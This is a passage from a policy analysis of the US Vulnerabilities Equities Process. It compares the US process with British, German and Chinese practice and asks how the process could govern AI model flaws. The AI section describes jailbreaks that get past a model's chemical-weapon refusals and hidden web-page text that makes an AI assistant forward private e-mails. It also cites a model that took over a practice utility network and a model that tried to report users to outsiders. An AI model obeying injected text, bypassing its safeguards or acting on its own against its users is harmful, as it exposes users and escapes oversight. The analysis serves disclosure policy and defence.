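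But the bill's list of members is less favorable to the defensive side than the Charter's. The permanent members would have been Homeland Security, Commerce, the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. Four of those six would probably have leaned toward keeping a disputed flaw secret. Treasury and Energy, which are permanent members today and likely allies of CISA, would have joined only for matters under their jurisdiction. So would the State Department and the Federal Trade Commission.

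For a flaw in a router that banks and power companies use, all four might have attended, and the defensive side could have had five of the ten votes even without the State Department. For a flaw in an obscure program, Homeland Security and Commerce might have been alone against the other four. The bill contains no voting rule and would have left the board to write its own procedure, so the chair could also have lost a dispute over the rules.

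The bill's main strength was its coverage. It would have required every agency head to submit any flaw that was not publicly known, with no exception for purchased flaws or those from foreign partners. It also defines "publicly known" more narrowly than the Charter does. A flaw would have been exempt only if somebody had published both the flaw and how to exploit it, even if the maker already knew about it. An agency that learned of an unpatched flaw from the maker would therefore have had to submit it to the process or release it under the board's guidelines. That would have closed the gap through which the NSA could use flaws that companies report to Gold Eagle.

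The FBI's purchase of the iPhone tool might still not have been covered, because the duty applied only to "information about a vulnerability", which the FBI had not bought.

The House sent the bill to its oversight committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB2481* (2017) records that it died there. No public explanation appears to exist, and the bill's failure may not need one, since most bills die in committee. The Charter, which came out six months later, probably also reduced the pressure for a law by making the rules and membership public.

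A law would last longer than a policy but be slower to correct. If Congress had passed the PATCH Act as written, Homeland Security might now be trying to get Treasury and Energy back onto the board as permanent members. A law would also be difficult to enforce, because a company can hardly sue over a flaw it doesn't know about, so Congress would have to rely on auditors. The bill would have required the inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies, to report every year on their work on the process. Schwartz and Knake wanted them to check whether individual decisions followed the criteria, which would be a stronger safeguard.

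### Publishing disagreements

Schwartz and Knake wanted the government to publish how many flaws it found, disclosed and retained each year, and how long on average it kept flaws before disclosing them. They argued that yearly totals would not expose intelligence sources or methods. The PATCH Act would have required similar totals, but not the average. Either proposal would improve on the current reporting requirements, which entitle the public to the number of disclosures but not the number of flaws retained.

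None of these totals would show whether CISA had changed a decision, and vote counts would miss disputes that the board settled by consensus. A better measure would compare the positions agencies take on the finder's recommendation with the results. The secretariat could make this comparison, since it already receives those positions.

Suppose the board reviewed 60 flaws in a year and Homeland Security opposed retaining 12 of them. If the board disclosed three of those 12, limited the use of four and kept five without limits, the department would have gained something in seven disputes. That count is far more informative about the department's influence than an overall disclosure rate of, say, 80 percent.

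Agencies could distort the figure by objecting to cases they didn't care about and then giving way. Officials might also speak less freely if they expected Congress to count how often they lost. And the numbers might be so small that a foreign intelligence service could learn something from them, though averaging over three years would reduce that risk. The published count of 39 disclosures has caused no known harm. If the government refused to publish the number of disagreements, it could still give it to the intelligence committees.

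### Buying the right to disclose

Under the partner exception, a seller's contract can prevent the board from reviewing a flaw. Schwartz and Knake wanted to ban such agreements. Under their proposal, agencies would have to buy exclusive rights, including the right to disclose, and sellers would have to promise not to sell the flaw to anyone else. Mozilla also wanted every flaw to go through the process.

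The obvious objection is cost, since a seller will charge more to give up other customers. CyberSecPolitics (2016), a blog that argued against widening the process, wrote that the government "is not a catch-all vulnerability bounty program" and lacked the budget to act like one. It also complained that policymakers were ignoring how quickly some missions need a tool. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because the government can't easily tell whether a foreign company has sold the same flaw twice.

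Agencies could still insist on contracts that let the board review a purchased flaw, even if the government had promised not to tell the maker about it for a year. CISA could then argue for limits on the flaw's use, or advise hospitals to switch off the affected feature. Some sellers would refuse because they would have to trust ten departments with the secret, but these contracts would cost much less than exclusive rights.

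### Limits on how long a flaw stays secret

Schwartz and Knake wanted agencies to disclose a flaw once they had achieved their objective or the balance of interests had changed. They did not propose a fixed time limit, and the PATCH Act would have required only "periodic review". The Charter made the review annual, but a flaw stays secret unless the board decides otherwise.

An expiry date would reverse that, and would help a defensive agency more than any other proposal here that gives it no extra votes. If permission to keep a flaw secret ran out after two years, the agency holding the flaw would need a majority to renew that permission. Suppose the board split as before, with four members for disclosure, four for retention and two undecided. If the undecided members then divided evenly, the 5–5 tie would keep the flaw secret under the current rule but lead to disclosure under an expiry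 rule.

A two-year limit could also reduce risk substantially. RAND estimates a 5.7 percent chance per year that someone else will find and publicize a flaw, which compounds to about 11 percent over two years and 34 percent over seven. The NSA had held the EternalBlue flaw since early 2012 at the latest, so a two-year limit would have forced a vote by early 2014, three years before WannaCry, though the agency might have won it.

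Time limits work badly for some uses. Cyber Command may want to save a flaw for a war that may never come, so nearly all of the flaw's value lies in the future. A strict limit might also encourage agencies to use a flaw as widely as possible before it expired, which would make it easier for others to discover. And an agency in the middle of an operation usually needs a replacement before it can give up a flaw. Schwartz and Knake proposed starting the search for a replacement as soon as the board decided to keep a flaw, and funding more research so that agencies could keep each flaw only briefly. They admitted that this would require "significant funding". AI has probably made this research cheaper, which strengthens the case for short limits that the board can extend.

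### Who knows what a flaw is worth?

Intelligence agencies can object to all these changes that they know a flaw's value best. They know which targets it reaches, what intelligence it has produced, and whether another method would work. A Commerce Department representative who votes to disclose the flaw may have only a rough idea of what the country would lose.

This is largely true of the benefit, but the decision also depends on the harm an attack would do to hospitals, banks and water plants, and CISA should know more about that. Both agencies have some evidence of how likely an enemy is to find the flaw. The NSA knows how hard the flaw was to discover and may see foreign hackers using it, while CISA hears about attacks from the victims.

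The argument therefore supports letting the NSA write the part of a submission about intelligence value, but it's a poor reason to let the NSA write the only recommendation. One simple change would be for a defensive agency to write a second recommendation, on the harm the flaw could cause, before anyone takes a position. That would take staff time, which CISA is short of, and would give more people early knowledge of the flaw.

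### Britain puts its defenders in the chair

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps protect companies and public bodies from attacks, much as CISA does. Unlike CISA, it is part of the signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, which published an outline of its Equities Process in November 2018. The default is to disclose, and GCHQ may keep a flaw only if there is a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. (IPCO, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, is the watchdog for British surveillance powers.)

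IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes three bodies that review flaws. A technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies examines the flaw first. It then goes to the Equity Board, which can include other departments. The board's chair usually comes from the NCSC and, as chair, answers to the NCSC's chief executive. The chief executive also chairs an oversight committee, which may take on cases the board refers to it.

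SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* quotes GCHQ's rule that "in exceptional cases" the NCSC's chief executive may refer a decision to GCHQ's director and, if necessary, the Foreign Secretary. The published text leaves that choice to the chief executive, so British intelligence officials who wanted to contest a decision would apparently have to persuade the person who made it. In the American process, any agency with a stake can contest the board's vote.

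SecurityWeek compared this to giving the FBI the main role in the United States. A closer comparison would be giving the final say to the head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, who would know about flaws early and have authority over them, but would also work for the NSA's director. The NCSC's chief has the same problem. SecurityWeek noted that Ciaran Martin, who then held the post, was also a director at GCHQ, and quoted a parliamentary committee that had heard of "unresolved tensions" in the arrangement. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the decision-makers came almost entirely from the intelligence community.

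Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, thought that separation would make matters worse. He argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that the spies would keep looking for flaws, and that a separate center would be "much less likely to see those vulnerabilities and have a voice". He was defending his own employer, but there is some support for his argument in what happened from 2010 to 2013, when the NSA apparently reviewed flaws without Homeland Security.

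Britain's other advantage is an outside inspector, IPCO. Its reports suggest that it can play an active part, though SecurityWeek doubted this because the law forbids IPCO to jeopardize operations. IPCO's staff sat in on an Equity Board meeting in 2019. IPCO found that GCHQ was making careful decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far it was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time. It also asked GCHQ to give ministers more oversight. No outsider has been able to publish findings of this kind about the American board.

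According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2022*, inspectors were satisfied that the process produced reasoned, well-recorded decisions. They were less sure that it covered flaws found or bought by other public authorities, and asked GCHQ to explain. A British police force that buys a phone-hacking tool may therefore present the same problem as the FBI did.

IPCO's role in the Equities Process became a legal duty in December 2022. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the process among several responsibilities IPCO has taken on without additional funding, and reports a budget cut of about 4 percent for 2025/26.

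### Germany has a separate agency but no process in law

Germany's defensive agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), is outside the intelligence services, but its independence is limited because it answers to the Interior Ministry, which also oversees the federal police and the domestic intelligence service. CISA is in a similar position within Homeland Security, which also includes the Secret Service.

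Researchers have been asking for a German process for years. *Schwachstellen-Management für mehr Sicherheit* (Herpig, 2018) set out how the state should handle zero-days. Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (2019), a foreign policy institute, found that German policy still had no constructive approach to the problem. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state has a duty to protect people from flaws it knows about, and must regulate by law how it handles them.

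Germany still appears to have no such law. In July 2026 the government presented plans for an intelligence reform that would give the services wider powers in cyberspace. *State Handling of Zero-Day-Vulnerabilities and Spyware* (Wischmeyer and Friedl, 2026), a legal report published that month, examines what the constitution would require of a German process. According to heise online's *Verfassungsschutz sieht kein Zero-Day-Problem durch mehr Befugnisse* (2026), the domestic intelligence service saw no zero-day problem in having more powers.

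The digital industry association Bitkom and the civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte disagreed. In their joint *Whitepaper zur Nachrichtendienstrechtsreform* (October 2026), they called for a mandatory review of every decision to keep a flaw secret, with public criteria and effective oversight. They also wanted the law to stop agencies from using contracts to avoid these safeguards, which would address the problem of purchased flaws.

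They also wanted to bar the BSI from telling the intelligence services, even voluntarily, about flaws that others report to it in confidence. This would encourage wary companies to keep reporting, much as a public promise about Gold Eagle might in the United States. But a complete ban would make it harder for the BSI to discuss a flaw with intelligence officers, who might be able to say that a foreign government was already exploiting it.

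### China collects flaws from their makers

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products there to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The ministry shares the reports with a police information center and the national computer emergency team. Researchers may not disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's maker.

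The rules also require makers to fix their flaws, so they have a defensive purpose. But the state learns about many flaws before a patch exists, and the published rules neither bar its hackers from using them in the meantime nor give a defensive agency a procedure for objecting. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the first year of the rules. The timing fits, but outsiders can't trace a particular attack to a particular report.

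### Does it help to be separate?

The three Western arrangements differ in more than where the defensive agency sits.

| Country | Defensive agency and its parent | Who decides | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA, in Homeland Security | Board of ten departments and agencies | National Security Council committees |
| Britain | NCSC, in GCHQ | Equity Board, usually with an NCSC chair | NCSC's chief, then exceptionally GCHQ's director and the Foreign Secretary |
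| Germany | BSI, under the Interior Ministry | No process in law | No public procedure |

Of the three agencies, the NCSC has on paper the most power over disclosure decisions and the least independence. The BSI is separate from the intelligence services but has no guaranteed say over the flaws they keep, and CISA shares one of ten votes. Separation alone therefore seems to give a defensive agency little influence. It needs to learn about flaws early and have some authority over whether they are disclosed. Britain provides both by keeping its defensive and intelligence staff in one organization.

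Independence matters more when the defenders and the spies strongly disagree. The head of the NCSC can overrule GCHQ's hackers, but has to work with them afterward and reports to the same director. A CISA official can oppose the NSA without risking a career there. The United States could get some of the British advantage without merging the agencies by posting CISA specialists to the NSA teams that find flaws. The specialists would see discoveries before the formal submission and could argue for disclosure while the NSA was still writing its recommendation. Some might adopt the NSA's outlook, but they would still have jobs at CISA to return to.

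Nobody outside government can check whether the British design leads to more disclosures. IPCO's findings on the process in 2019 and 2022 don't include how many flaws GCHQ retained or how often the NCSC overruled the people who wanted to use one. Inspectors could find the decisions careful and well recorded whether the NCSC's chief blocked half of those people's requests or approved them all.

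## Could the process handle dangerous capabilities and flaws in AI models?

A government tester who examines an AI model might find a bug in the software that runs it, a way to bypass the model's safeguards, or an alarming ability that nobody expected. The VEP covers the software bug. It may cover the bypass, depending on how officials read a few words in the Charter. It does not cover the ability, because an ability isn't a weakness in a system.

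Several of the Charter's rules would suit findings about AI models, but Executive Order 14409, which now governs some of these findings, has no equivalent for most of those rules.

### Three invented findings and the Charter's definitions

The U.S. Government's Charter applies to flaws in "information systems and technologies". It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components, including its internal controls, that someone could exploit or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information.

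Suppose an NSA analyst finds a bug in a popular open-source program that companies use to run AI models on their servers. An outsider can read other customers' conversations by sending a malformed request. This bug clearly fits the definition, and the program's developers can patch it. If they don't already know about it, the NSA has to submit it or use an exception, just as it would for a bug in a web browser.

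Suppose a tester finds a way to phrase a request that gets a company's model to help with a chemical weapon, although the company trained it to refuse. People in the field call this kind of model flaw a jailbreak. It arguably fits the definition too, since a safeguard is an internal control and someone can exploit its weakness. But the fit is awkward, because no files leak, no computer stops working, and any harm happens outside the system.

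The Charter also excludes "misuse of available device features". A jailbreak should still count as a flaw, because it gets around a barrier the maker built. Attackers have broken into many websites by typing commands into a login form, and security engineers call that a flaw in the website, even though the form is meant to be typed into. However, an official could argue that a chatbot is meant to answer questions, so a jailbreak only misuses the text box. The agency that finds a jailbreak makes the first decision about whether to submit it, and an agency that wanted to use it would have a strong reason to prefer that argument.

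Some model flaws fit the process better. For example, text hidden in a web page could make a company's AI assistant forward private e-mails to a stranger, harming the company by leaking confidential information. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, groups attacks that deceive a model or poison its training data with attacks on traditional software flaws, and argues for applying existing disclosure policies to all of them.

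Finally, suppose testers connect a model to a practice copy of a water utility's network, and the model takes control of the pumps without human help. This is a dangerous capability, not a defect that the developer could correct. If the model used a zero-day in the pump controller, that zero-day belongs in the VEP. But the board would review the controller's flaw without considering the model's ability to find others.

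| Invented finding | A weakness in a system? | Main obstacle in the Charter | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in a program that runs models | Yes | None | The program's developers |
| Way past a model's safeguards | Arguably | The exclusion for misused features | The model's developer, perhaps only partly |
| Ability to take over a utility unaided | No | The Charter covers only weaknesses | Nobody, though utilities can prepare |

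The process is also hard to apply to model flaws because a flaw counts as publicly known, and so needs no review, once the model's maker is aware of it. AI companies know in general that jailbreaks can get past their safeguards. If that general awareness is enough, no jailbreak would qualify for review, but if the maker has to know the particular method, nearly every new variation might qualify, and there could be thousands. The Charter's drafters had no reason to address this question in 2017, and no public guidance appears to have settled it since.

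### Who would find them?

The government's main civilian testers work at a small center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The center opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

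The center depends on developers' cooperation. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) describes voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, which let the center test their models before release. In September 2025 both companies reported that the center and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in their defenses against jailbreaks. The testers told the developers about these weaknesses without needing a board's approval.

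Cooperation has been uneven. Egan and colleagues, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a policy institute, could not tell how much Google and xAI were sharing. They also cite a report that lawyers advised one leading developer against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose the company to liability or regulation. Openness can also draw criticism, as it did when Anthropic disclosed that one of its models would sometimes try to report users' misconduct to outsiders. Later tests found similar behavior in other companies' models.

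DualChem, a test that Scale AI developed with the center, shows that one test can reveal both a dangerous capability and a flaw in a model. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 leading models. The typical model answered about half the questions correctly and the best about 67 percent, which is a measure of capability. Scale also found that models usually answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dangerous, which is evidence of a flaw in their safeguards. The government might want to handle the two kinds of findings differently.

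The center is in a weak position to argue for disclosure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a description of the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. Burns's successor resigned within months. In November the center had an acting director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

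Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, under the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Critics told the AP they worried that the administration might mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. That danger differs from the one in the VEP, where agencies keep flaws secret to use them. Others thought a closer connection to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

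The NSA could find model flaws and dangerous capabilities too, since it uses Anthropic's models and helps test new ones under the executive order. Unlike the center, it gathers foreign intelligence. A way to make a foreign ministry's AI assistant reveal what it has read would be as useful to the agency as a flaw in the ministry's copy of Windows. Nothing public shows that the NSA holds such a flaw, or how it would decide what to do with one.

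### Where the comparison with software fails

The VEP assumes that a maker who learns about a flaw can fix it, which is usually true for software. CERT/CC, a center that helps researchers and software makers coordinate disclosures, distinguishes between when a maker learns about a flaw and later events, such as when the maker finishes a fix and when users install it. According to CERT/CC's analysis, the VEP deals only with the first of these events. It is reasonable for the government to act at that point if a fix normally follows.

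Disclosing a flaw in an AI model to its developer may not lead to a fix. In a paper on AI security policy, Rescorla (2026) argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. If a developer trains a model to refuse one kind of request, a determined user can look for another. The developer can also watch for suspicious accounts and close them, which limits the damage but doesn't fix the flaw.

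This weakens the case for disclosure less than it seems to. Using the same symbols as for software, let *V* be the yearly value of keeping the flaw and *r* × *L* the expected yearly loss from attacks. Let *f* be the chance that telling the maker leads to a working fix. Disclosure then prevents an expected loss of *f* × *r* × *L*, but it costs the government only *f* × *V*, because the flaw keeps working if the fix fails. If *D* now stands for the harm that might come from the report itself, such as a leak, telling the maker pays when

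*f* × (*r* × *L* − *V*) > *D*

Suppose the expected loss is $5 million, the flaw is worth $2 million to the government, and *D* is $600,000. Disclosure is worthwhile if the chance of a fix is above 20 percent. If careful handling of the report cuts *D* to $60,000, the threshold falls to 2 percent. A low chance of a fix is therefore a better reason to report the flaw privately than to hide it from the developer.

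Open-weight models are a harder case. Their developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and cannot recall the copies. People who still run old copies of Windows have a reason to update because they are the likely victims of an attack, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon controls the copy and will never install a safer version. People can also often remove a downloaded model's safeguards by training it further, so a secret jailbreak for it has little value to attackers or spies. However, a business that runs the same model as an assistant and wants to protect it from hidden instructions would install a fix.

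A flaw found in one AI model can also affect other products. Ruth Appel, a researcher quoted by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), says flaws are often "transferable" to systems with similar training data or designs. The government might have to tell a dozen developers, some of them foreign, and each additional recipient raises the chance of a leak. Software has a similar problem when many products share the same faulty code, and coordinated disclosure was designed to deal with it. But engineers can search for shared code, whereas they have to try a jailbreak on another model to learn whether it works there.

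Transferable flaws also make it harder to decide what to do about a rival state's model. Healey thought any sensible process would keep flaws secret if they were in a Chinese firewall that few Americans used. By the same reasoning, an intelligence agency would keep a flaw in a Chinese military model secret. But if the flaw also works on American models, the agency faces the same dilemma as with a bug in Windows, which both countries use. Keeping flaws in Chinese open-weight models secret could also expose the American businesses that build products on them.

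In September 2025 the center reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were more susceptible than American ones to certain attacks. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised this work in the letter reprinted in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), saying it helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. But an overall result like this can be public while a particular method of attack stays secret, so the report isn't evidence that intelligence agencies would disclose a method they found useful.

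Publishing a method can teach attackers, and for some dangers defenders may have no fix to install. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* notes that Anthropic runs a tightly closed program for reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, but a more open one for cyber misuse. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up its cyber program after the government had reportedly suspended access to the company's Fable 5 model within days of launch. One could also defend the difference on the grounds that a network's owner can improve its defenses in a week, while a city cannot do the same against a new pathogen.

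Publishing results is less risky than publishing methods. Britain's AI Security Institute published its finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks (reported in the newsletter *Policy Pulse*, 2026). An attacker learns from this that the model is worth trying, but not how to misuse it. Scale likewise published DualChem's overall results but withheld the questions, mainly to stop developers from training their models on them.

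### A default of disclosure and "as appropriate"

Under the Charter, the government discloses a flaw unless an agency shows an overriding interest in keeping it secret. The executive order, as published in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to test models' cyber capabilities, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order creates no presumption in favor of sharing, sets no deadline for it, and requires no periodic review of assessments the agencies withhold.

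Comparing the order with the Charter is a little unfair to the order, because the two deal with different things. An assessment of what a model can do may reveal classified details of how the government attacks networks. A developer that volunteers its model will learn at least whether the model qualifies as a covered frontier model, since the 30 days of government access depend on that. The order also allows sharing with researchers, a wider group than the makers whom agencies normally notify under the Charter.

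Still, a developer might hear that its model passed the threshold and never learn what the testers saw. Suppose the testers found that the model could disable a common brand of security software. The developer could train the model to refuse such tasks, and the security company could improve its product, but only if somebody told them. The zero-days the model used would presumably go through the VEP, while disclosure of its general skill at this kind of attack would fall under "as appropriate". The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a finding like DualChem's about chemistry does not come under this provision.

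Who decides what is appropriate is disputed. Senator Budd wrote that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments. The order does give the director "such a determination", but the preceding sentence uses "determine" for the threshold, not for sharing, so his reading is possible but strained. It would mean that the NSA, which may want to use a capability, decides whether the developer hears about it. Otherwise the three agencies decide together, which gives CISA some say.

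The center's own public reports have been on hold since June. Officials wanted a pause while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Five months later, the AP reported that the center had still not resumed them. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), posted on 24 November, the center did ask for public comments on a draft about how to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives someone beyond what that person could already do. Outsiders can therefore comment on the testing method without seeing the results for particular models.

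The rules for sharing are just as hard to see. In November the administration declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The hospitals and utilities that depend on developers' models therefore have no way to know whether the framework contains a strong promise to tell developers about flaws.

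### Rules worth carrying over

A default of disclosure would suit AI findings if the government decided separately whether to tell the developer, whether to warn those at risk, and whether to publish. The VEP mostly treats these as one decision. For a software flaw, telling the maker leads to a patch, which protects users and eventually makes the flaw public. For a jailbreak, the government could tell the developer by default and then decide whether to publish anything. For a dangerous capability, the people who most need to know may be those the model could harm. The government could advise a water utility to disconnect its pumps from the internet without explaining exactly how a model took over the practice network. The Charter already allows such advice as an alternative to full disclosure.

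Secrecy may also protect the public in a way it seldom does with software. If only one company's model can design a dangerous pathogen, restricting access to the model and keeping the method of eliciting this ability secret are both defensive measures. A default of disclosure would be reckless here if it meant telling everyone, but not if it meant telling only the developer and the relevant health officials.

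Deadlines matter more for capabilities than for software flaws. Egan and colleagues write that once a leading model shows a capability, the same capability "reliably appears" in foreign, cheaper or open-weight models soon afterwards. In VEP terms, rediscovery is almost certain, and only its date is unknown. While an agency hides a capability, defenders lose months they could have used to prepare. The order's 30-day window is one possible deadline, because testers could give the developer their findings before it releases the model to anyone else. A slower report might arrive after other companies had built products on the model.

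Any board that reviewed these findings would need defensive agencies in addition to CISA, which has expertise in network attacks but little reason to employ experts on disease. The Department of Health and Human Services, which has no permanent seat on the present board, would be an obvious addition for biological findings. The Commerce Department has a seat and could send someone from the center, though the center has no permanent head.

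The Charter's yearly review of retained flaws would be too slow, since developers now release new models every few months. It would be better for the board to reconsider a secret capability whenever a freely downloadable model reached the same level on the government's tests, because secrecy would then mainly keep defenders from knowing about it. The board could also review a jailbreak whenever the developer released a new version of the affected model. There would be little reason to keep the jailbreak secret if it no longer worked, and more people would be exposed to it if it still did.

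### What people have proposed

No proposal published in 2025 or 2026 appears to set out a complete equities process for AI models. Several deal with parts of one.

The closest proposal in spirit is *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, which the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published while President Biden's AI order was still in force. It lists the VEP among the existing arrangements that an early warning system could draw on, but finds no clear channel or standard for reporting capabilities to the government. In one of its examples, CISA confirms that a model can find certain flaws in old systems, then arranges for the developer and infrastructure companies to use the model to find and patch them. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos in 2026, though it chose the participants itself.

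Egan and colleagues want the center to lead the government's work on AI risks and to receive $59.2 million a year instead of its current $10 million. They also want the White House science office and the National Security Council to jointly run a working group on AI and national security that would report regularly to Congress. Such a group could host an equities process. Their plan for it covers coordination and readiness, but they don't say how to decide whether an agency may keep a finding to itself.

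Other proposals concern flaws that outsiders find. According to Stanford HAI, a 2025 paper with the computer scientist Percy Liang as senior author proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse for known AI flaws and what developers are doing about them. At present, people often e-mail a developer about a flaw and hear nothing more about it. The AI Frontiers article says its writers had to contact people they knew inside the companies to get attention for jailbreaks, which most researchers cannot do. A government tester probably has better contacts than an academic, but a federal policy of disclosing flaws by default would achieve little if nobody at the developer read the reports.

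Two proposals would make the process under the executive order more open. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. This somewhat overstates the director's role, since the tests are a joint task. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. An August article in Tech Policy Press argues that the government could keep its tests classified but announce the thresholds that trigger a review, much as export rules use public figures for processor speed.

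Neither would settle what happens to a finding once an agency has it. *Policy Pulse* identified a similar gap within two weeks of the order, writing that the order "specifies no disclosure pathway" for the flaws that models find. The Charter partly covers zero-days, but nothing comparable exists for the capability itself.

### Would a board restrain secrecy or legitimize it?

Supporters of an equities board for AI could point out that the NSA uses AI models, helps to test them and may benefit from their weaknesses. Without a board, the agency can probably keep a jailbreak secret by deciding that the VEP Charter does not apply, and no defender would get to object. A board would at least require the NSA to describe the flaw to people with other interests and to defend its choice again later. The VEP's dormant years, when the NSA apparently reviewed software flaws alone, support this argument.

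A board might also help with findings whose danger no single agency can judge. For example, a chemist at the center may know that a model gives useful answers about a toxic compound, while an intelligence officer knows that a hostile group has been looking for that compound.

The main objection is that a board could make secrecy respectable where it is now unusual. When the center helped OpenAI and Anthropic find weaknesses in their safeguards, the companies got the results and could act on them. If the center first had to circulate each weakness to ten departments, several of which run intelligence or police operations, developers would learn of some jailbreaks later than they do now and might never learn of a few. Officials could then say that each decision to withhold a weakness followed a careful interagency review, and outsiders could not check this, just as they cannot with zero-days.

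AI developers cooperate with the government voluntarily, and a company that suspected it of saving its model's flaws for spies to use might stop offering early access. The NSA can study any software that is on sale, but an AI developer can withhold an unreleased model, which gives it more bargaining power than Microsoft had over EternalBlue. The administration's use of export controls in June shows that this power has limits.

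Putting the intelligence agencies in charge of the board would make these problems worse, and the NSA's roles in the VEP and under the executive order suggest this could happen. A new board would probably start with the same departments as the VEP, because they have cleared staff and secure rooms, and CISA could then be outvoted on jailbreaks as well as zero-days.

Much of this objection applies to a board that reviews every finding. The Charter already exempts from review any flaws that come from outside researchers if an agency intends to disclose them quickly, and an AI process could extend that exemption to all findings. Testers would tell the developer at once unless an agency asked for a delay, and the board would review only those requests. If the board had not approved a request within, say, ten business days, the testers would tell the developer. The center could keep working with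 developers as it does now, and an agency that wanted to keep a finding secret would have to get approval in time.

This design would do less about flaws that the NSA finds on its own, because the center's testers could not report flaws they didn't know about. The NSA would have to bring those to the board itself, and it would be tempted to read the definitions narrowly. The White House could remove the easiest excuse for withholding them by adding a sentence to the Charter which says that a way past a safeguard counts as a vulnerability, even when the developer knows that its safeguards are imperfect. That change would not require creating a board.
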